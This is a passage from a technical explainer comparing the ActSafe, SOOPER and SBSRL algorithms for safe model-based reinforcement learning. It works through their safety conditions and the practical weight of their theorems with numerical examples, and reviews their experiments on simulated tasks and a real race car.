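
All three algorithms work with a constrained MDP, so a policy counts as safe if its expected cost per episode is within a budget $d$. The agent does not know the true dynamics, but its world model gives a prediction and an error bar for every state and action. Every dynamics function that stays within a certain number of error bars of the prediction counts as plausible. If $\mathcal M_n$ is the set of plausible functions in episode $n$ and $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $f$, the agent may use $\pi$ only if

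$$\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n} J_c(\pi,f)\;\le\;d .$$

Suppose a car has a cost budget of 25 and its tyres could have low, medium or high grip. A fast route would cost 31, 18 or 10 respectively, and a slow route would cost 20, 12 or 8. At first, only the slow route is permitted. If driving it shows that the grip is not low, the fast route costs at most 18 and becomes permitted, although the car has never tried it. A single measurement can certify many policies in this way because they all depend on the same dynamics.

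The agent learns most by going where the plausible models disagree. For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe ignores reward and picks, from the policies it has certified, the one whose path has the largest expected sum of error bars. It then switches to maximising reward. ActSafe includes the first stage because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and an agent that only pursues reward may never collect the data needed to certify that policy.

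In the theory, ActSafe starts from a set of safe policies and adds a new policy $\pi$ if it is close enough to a certified policy $\pi'$:

$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\;\le\;d .$$

$P_n(\pi')$ is the highest cost of $\pi'$ under any plausible model, and $D$ limits how much the change of policy can add:

$$D(\pi,\pi')=E_{\pi'}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[\min\{L_c\Delta_t,\,2C_{\max}\}+T\,C_{\max}\min\Big\{\frac{L_f\Delta_t}{\sigma},\,1\Big\}\Big].$$

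Here $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two policies' actions at step $t$, $T$ is the episode length, $C_{\max}$ is the maximum cost per step, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in the dynamics, and $L_c$ and $L_f$ are Lipschitz constants for the cost and dynamics. The second term is large because a different action now can change every later state.

With episodes of 100 steps, a highest cost of 1, both Lipschitz constants at 1 and noise of 0.1, $D$ is about 100,000 times the difference in actions. If the certified policy's cost is at most 20 and the budget is 25, the new policy's actions may differ from the certified policy's by at most 0.00005. At that rate, changing an action by 1 would take 20,000 expansions. The number of episodes in the theorem also grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

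As and colleagues acknowledge that this expansion rule is generally difficult to evaluate in continuous spaces. Their practical version builds on Dreamer, an existing method for learning world models. They tested it on Safety Gym and on RWRL, a benchmark that adds safety constraints to standard simulated control tasks. It handled camera images and had significantly fewer constraint violations than earlier methods, but this is weaker than the theorem's guarantee that every policy used in training meets the budget.

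### SOOPER's running account of cost

SOOPER does not keep a set of certified policies. It needs one cautious backup policy, which engineers can train in a simulator or from recorded data, and it checks every action before the agent takes it. At step $t$ the learning policy proposes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The agent carries it out only if

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau\;+\;\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d ,$$

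where $c_\tau$ is the cost at step $\tau$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The first term is the cost so far. $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes $a_t$ now and then follows the backup policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the backup policy takes over.

Take an episode with a budget of 5 and $\gamma=0.9$, in which the agent pays a cost of 1 at steps 0 and 2.

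| Step | Cost so far | Pessimistic future cost $Q$ | Discount | Total | In control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.00 | Learning policy |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 4.15 | Learning policy |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.2 | 0.81 | 4.40 | Learning policy |
| 3 | 1.81 | 5.0 | 0.729 | 5.46 | Backup policy |

At step 3 the proposed action would bring the total to 5.46, so the agent does not take it. The backup policy can still finish within budget, because the check at step 2 already covered the cost of the action taken then, followed by the backup. On average, the total should therefore be no more than 4.40. In the proof by Wendl and colleagues, the backup, once called, stays in control for the rest of the episode, although their pseudocode repeats the check at every step.

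Finding the worst plausible model is intractable, so SOOPER uses the model's central prediction and adds an uncertainty penalty to each step's cost. Suppose the 5.0 at step 3 consists of 3.2 in predicted cost and 1.8 in penalty. If later episodes reduce the penalty to 0.6, the total falls to $1.81+0.729\times3.8=4.58$, and the learning policy may take the same action.

For the proof, the penalty must be the size of the error bars multiplied by

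$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta}{\sigma} ,$$

where $d_s$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the number of error bars in the confidence interval and $\bar C$ is the larger of the highest cost per step and a cap on the kernel. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\bar C=1$, seven state variables, $\beta=2$ and noise of 0.1, $\lambda$ is about 7,200. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would then add about 720 to the discounted cost, although the true discounted cost can never exceed 100. With such a penalty, the backup policy would rarely give up control. Wendl and colleagues also ran a simulated test with several penalty sizes. Larger ones kept the agent within budget more consistently and cost it little reward.

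### Practice runs that end early

The learning policy trains mostly inside the world model, where its dangerous mistakes cause no harm. These practice runs have no cost budget. A run ends whenever the agent would have to call the backup policy, and the agent then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the backup would still earn.

Suppose the backup policy would earn at least 4 by driving a long way round some obstacles, and a direct route would earn 7. If the direct route fails the safety check at the first step, the practice run ends with a reward of 4, so the agent gains nothing by trying that route. If a slightly wider route earns 6 and passes every check, the agent learns to take it. The practice problem is an unconstrained MDP, so standard deep learning algorithms can solve it without the Lagrange multipliers that other methods have to adjust.

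SAILR, a 2021 algorithm by Wagener, Boots and Cheng, also ends a run when a backup policy has to step in. According to Wendl and colleagues, the designer has to choose the reward given when a run ends this way. SAILR's guarantee for the final policy also depends on interventions becoming rare over time, which the theory does not ensure. SOOPER bases the reward at the end of such a run on the backup's expected performance. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in tests with a simulated cart-pole and race car, the agent had no way to learn that its plans would trigger the backup, and it did not reach the best safe performance.

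SOOPER also adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward in the practice runs, so a single policy both pursues reward and gathers information. ActSafe can perform arbitrarily badly at the task during its separate exploration stage, and its theorem covers only the final policy's reward. SOOPER's theorem bounds the total regret over $N$ episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero if the dynamics are smooth enough.

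Besides serving as a precaution, the backup policy gives the agent a good place to start. In one Safety Gym test, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. SOOPER started from a policy trained on the larger goal and learned quickly. When they kept that starting policy for the learner but replaced the backup with a hand-written rule that only braked, the agent stayed within budget but learned more slowly. Two versions whose learning policy started from scratch did not converge in 200 episodes.

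But the theory requires the backup policy to meet the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and to have a future cost no higher than the best policy's from every state. A policy trained on recordings of careful driving may meet the first condition but not the second. If the learning policy brings the car into a fast slide, for example, a backup with no slides in its training data may handle it worse than an expert policy would. The safety check should then detect the high expected cost and intervene earlier, so the agent stays safe but may never learn to use the slide. Wendl and colleagues say that in such cases SOOPER converges to the best policy it can safely reach with the given backup.

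### SBSRL's sampled worlds

SBSRL replaces the search for the worst plausible model with a list of models drawn at random. Before learning starts, the agent draws $M$ complete dynamics functions from its Gaussian process. In each episode it looks for the policy with the highest reward under the central prediction, subject to

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\;\le\;d-\Delta_\zeta\qquad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M .$$

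With enough draws, at least one is likely to be within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. Nobody knows which one, so the policy has to satisfy the constraint in all of them. The true cost can still be slightly higher than the cost in the closest model, and the margin $\Delta_\zeta$ allows for that difference.

Suppose the budget is 25, the margin is 2, and a policy's cost is 18, 21 and 24 in three sampled models. The average is 21, but SBSRL rejects the policy because 24 is above 23, the budget minus the margin. If the third model is closest to reality, the true cost could be as high as 26.

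As data comes in, the agent moves any part of a sampled function that lies outside the current confidence interval to the interval's nearest edge. If the true function lies inside the interval, this can only bring the sampled function closer to it, so a model that was close at the start remains close. The sampled costs then tend to move closer to each other, and more policies pass the test.

SBSRL also turns exploration into a constraint. The expected sum of error bars over an episode must reach a threshold. If the threshold is 3 and the safe policy with the highest reward has an expected sum of 4, the agent uses that policy unchanged. If the sum is only 2, the agent must find a safe policy with a sum of at least 3, even if its reward is lower. When no safe policy reaches the threshold, the agent already knows all of them well enough and stops exploring. Vignola and colleagues argue that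 this is easier to manage than a bonus like SOOPER's, which can lead to too much or too little exploration if the designer sets it badly.

### The theorems in higher dimensions

None of these algorithms needs a grid of states, and some of their formulas grow only moderately with the number of state variables. In ActSafe's theorem, the terms that explicitly contain this number grow by a factor of about 2,300 as it rises from 2 to 45, which is far slower than exponential growth. However, the number of sampled models that SBSRL needs does grow exponentially, as does the information gain for all three algorithms.

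Suppose a random function from the Gaussian process matches one component of the true dynamics closely enough with probability $p$. SBSRL draws the components independently, so a random model matches all $d_s$ of them with probability $p^{d_s}$. To have at least one match with probability $1-\delta$, the agent needs

$$M\;\ge\;\frac{\log\delta}{\log\big(1-p^{\,d_s}\big)},\qquad p=e^{-(B^2/2+\varphi)} .$$

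$B$ is the assumed RKHS norm bound, and $\varphi$ measures how rarely a random function stays within $\zeta$ of zero. Vignola and colleagues do not work out examples, but with $B=1$, $\varphi=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, $p$ is 0.22 and their formula gives these numbers:

| State variables | Example | Sampled models needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Pendulum | 59 |
| 4 | Cart-pole | 1,208 |
| 7 | Race car, current state only | 109,000 |
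| 10 | | 9.8 million |
| 45 | Race car, with recent history | $6\times10^{29}$ |

Setting $\varphi=1$ is generous, because it assumes that a random function stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere with a probability of 37%. The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ equals $\zeta\sqrt{d_s}\,T^2C_{\max}/\sigma$ and must be smaller than the room that the initial safe policy leaves in the budget. With two state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1, noise of 0.1 and 5 units of room, $\zeta$ must be below 0.000035. If the kernel gives identical inputs a similarity of 1, the probability that a random function is that close to zero at even a single point is less than 3 in 100,000. This makes $\varphi$ at least 10.5, and the pendulum would need about 10 billion models.

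Vignola and colleagues describe their bound as a conservative worst case for a very general class of problems. They found that far fewer samples were enough in practice, and used 30 with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural networks. With 30 samples, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula cannot hold for more than four state variables, whatever the value of $\varphi$. The safety they observed in larger systems therefore does not follow from this lemma. It may have occurred because the true dynamics are much easier to approximate than the worst case, or because a policy can stay within budget even when none of the sampled models is close to reality everywhere.

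The information gain limits what the theorems can promise about reward. Vignola and colleagues prove that SBSRL finishes exploring if the cube of the information gain grows more slowly than the number of measurements. ActSafe's theorem leads to the same condition if its confidence intervals widen with the information gain in the usual way. Wendl and colleagues bound SOOPER's total regret by a multiple of

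$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N ,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the information gain. The average regret shrinks to zero only if this product grows more slowly than $N$.

Under the known bound for Matérn kernels, the information gain after $N$ measurements grows roughly as $N^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, where $d$ now counts both state and action variables and $\nu$ is the kernel's smoothness. Putting this into the two conditions gives

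$$\frac{3d}{2\nu+d}<1\;\Rightarrow\;\nu>d,\qquad\qquad \frac72\cdot\frac{d}{2\nu+d}<\frac12\;\Rightarrow\;\nu>3d .$$

A pendulum has two state variables and one action, so SBSRL's condition requires a smoothness $\nu$ above 3 and SOOPER's requires one above 9. For a race car with seven state variables and two actions, the thresholds are 9 and 27. A common choice, $\nu=2.5$, meets neither condition even for the pendulum. The existing proofs don't apply at or below these thresholds, which are calculated from the papers' formulas, but a sharper proof might lower them.

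The squared-exponential kernel, which assumes extremely smooth dynamics, satisfies both conditions in any dimension. But its bound on information gain grows as $(\log N)^{d+1}$, and the theorems raise that to a high power. Ignoring constants, SOOPER's regret bound for the pendulum becomes informative, by falling below $N$, only after about $10^{60}$ episodes. For SBSRL, the cube of the information gain falls below the number of measurements only after about $10^{20}$ measurements.

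SOOPER's regret bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of actions. The factor arises because the proof compares the best policy with a backup policy that chooses its actions at random around a central value. If each action ranges from −1 to 1 and the backup's standard deviation is 0.5, every additional action multiplies this factor by at least 1,900.

The safety proofs do not depend on these results about reward. If the smoothness condition fails, the agent still stays within its budget as long as the other assumptions hold, but it may keep exploring indefinitely or never improve much on its starting policy.

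### Experiments with Gaussian processes and with ensembles

In the experiments closest to SBSRL's theory, Vignola and colleagues used Gaussian processes to swing up a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart, running each task five times. SBSRL stayed within its budget in every episode, while a version that enforced the constraint only under the central prediction exceeded the budget in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy faster than ActSafe, which used its first three or five episodes only to explore.

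Even these runs differed from the theory in more than the number of samples. The theory keeps the sampled functions fixed throughout learning, apart from the corrections described above. In the main experiments, the planner instead drew each predicted step independently, which is faster and matches ActSafe's method, but the proof does not cover it. A separate test with fixed functions gave similar rewards and no violations. The planner also enforced the constraints through fixed penalties, so it solved the constrained problem only approximately.

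For larger tasks, the researchers used ensembles of neural networks, all trained to predict the same next state. The standard deviation of the networks' predictions replaces the Gaussian process's error bar. All of SOOPER's experiments used this version.

| Algorithm and task | World model | Runs | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SBSRL, pendulum and cart-pole | Gaussian process, 30 samples | 5 | Within budget |
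| SBSRL, Safety Gym and RWRL | Ensemble, 5 samples | 25 | Within budget |
| SOOPER, five simulated tasks | Ensemble | 5 | Within budget |
| SOOPER, cart-pole from images | Ensemble on encoded images | 5 | Within budget, near-optimal reward |
| SOOPER, real race car | Ensemble | 5 | Within budget, about twice the backup's reward |
| SBSRL, real race car | Ensemble, 5 samples | 3 | Within budget, more reward than at the start |

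Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, training the backup policy in one simulator and letting the agent learn in another with different dynamics. The race-car task was a demanding test because only the second simulator included the forces between tyres and ground. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO and a primal-dual method, all of which started from the same backup policy. Only SOOPER stayed within budget in all five tasks. Its reward on each task also roughly matched or exceeded that of any other method that met the budget.

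The image test used three consecutive greyscale pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers in total. Wendl and colleagues first trained a policy on images from a simulator with slightly different dynamics, and kept its encoder, the part of the network that compresses an image into a short list of features. SOOPER's world model then predicted how these features would change, not the pictures themselves. If the encoder had dropped a detail that mattered for safety, the world model could not have recovered it.

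Both groups also used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind some tyres. The car received 60 commands per second, and delays in the controls and the motion-tracking system made it hard to predict. Vignola and colleagues therefore gave SBSRL the last five measurements along with the commands sent at those times. The car has seven state variables and two controls, so this adds up to 45 inputs. Many of these inputs are closely related, because the car's position barely changes in a sixtieth of a second. This makes the task much simpler than one with 45 independent variables, although this many inputs would still be difficult for a Gaussian process.

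Vignola and colleagues trained SBSRL's world model on 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but mediocre policy before the agent took control. The agent then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. Its cost stayed within budget, while a version that used only the ensemble's average estimate had higher costs. SOOPER also stayed within budget, both when it started from a backup policy trained in a simulator and when it started from one trained on 25,000 recorded transitions, or roughly ten minutes of driving.

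SBSRL's budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres, since the cost was the kinetic energy lost in hitting them. The budget applied only to the expected cost, so a single episode could exceed it. The published curves average over the runs, so they can stay under the budget even when one run exceeds it. For example, if three runs had costs of 0, 5 and 35 in the same episode, the curve would show 13.3. SOOPER's simulated results give a better estimate of expected cost because they average over 128 episodes, but they report the undiscounted cost, whereas its theorem limits the discounted cost.

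### When all the networks agree and are wrong

Vignola and colleagues call the neural-network version of SBSRL an "empirical heuristic" to which the theorems for Gaussian processes do not apply. Its most important unproved assumption is that the true dynamics lie within the error bars everywhere. The networks in an ensemble learn from the same data and differ mainly because training starts from different random weights. If the car has only driven on a dry floor, all five networks may predict normal grip on a wet patch. Their disagreement would then be small even though their predictions are wrong, and the safety check would let the car drive on.

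No theorem ensures that at least one of five trained networks is close to the true dynamics. The formula for the number of samples applies to random functions from a Gaussian process, and training more networks would not help if they all made the same mistake. Other networks estimate each policy's future cost, and in these versions the agent also has to learn the cost function. Each of these estimates can be too low. As and colleagues point out that their guarantees extend to any model with reliable error bars, and that methods exist to recalibrate a neural network's error bars. But recalibration uses recorded data, so it cannot show whether the error bars are wide enough in places the agent has not yet visited.

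Wendl and colleagues report that the ensemble gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice, and their experiments support this. SOOPER stayed within budget even when the real dynamics differed from those in which the backup had trained. It also stayed within budget when they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, a kind of noise that the theorem does not cover. In comparisons by Vignola and colleagues, versions that ignored the disagreement between networks had higher costs on the real car, so the disagreement evidently contained useful information about danger.

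In all these tests, though, the agent began with a backup policy suited to the task, thousands of recorded transitions, or both. For the SBSRL tests in Safety Gym and RWRL, the policy that collected the initial data was allowed to be unsafe, so harm could occur before the researchers began measuring safety. The experiments show that an ensemble can keep an agent within budget while the agent improves on behaviour it already knows, but they provide little evidence about an agent that encounters a kind of danger missing from its data.

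Both groups also list two open problems that would remain even with perfect error bars. Their guarantees limit the expected cost of an episode, and extending them to safety in every state is future work. Their agents also need a reset after each episode, so the race car had to return to its starting position every time.
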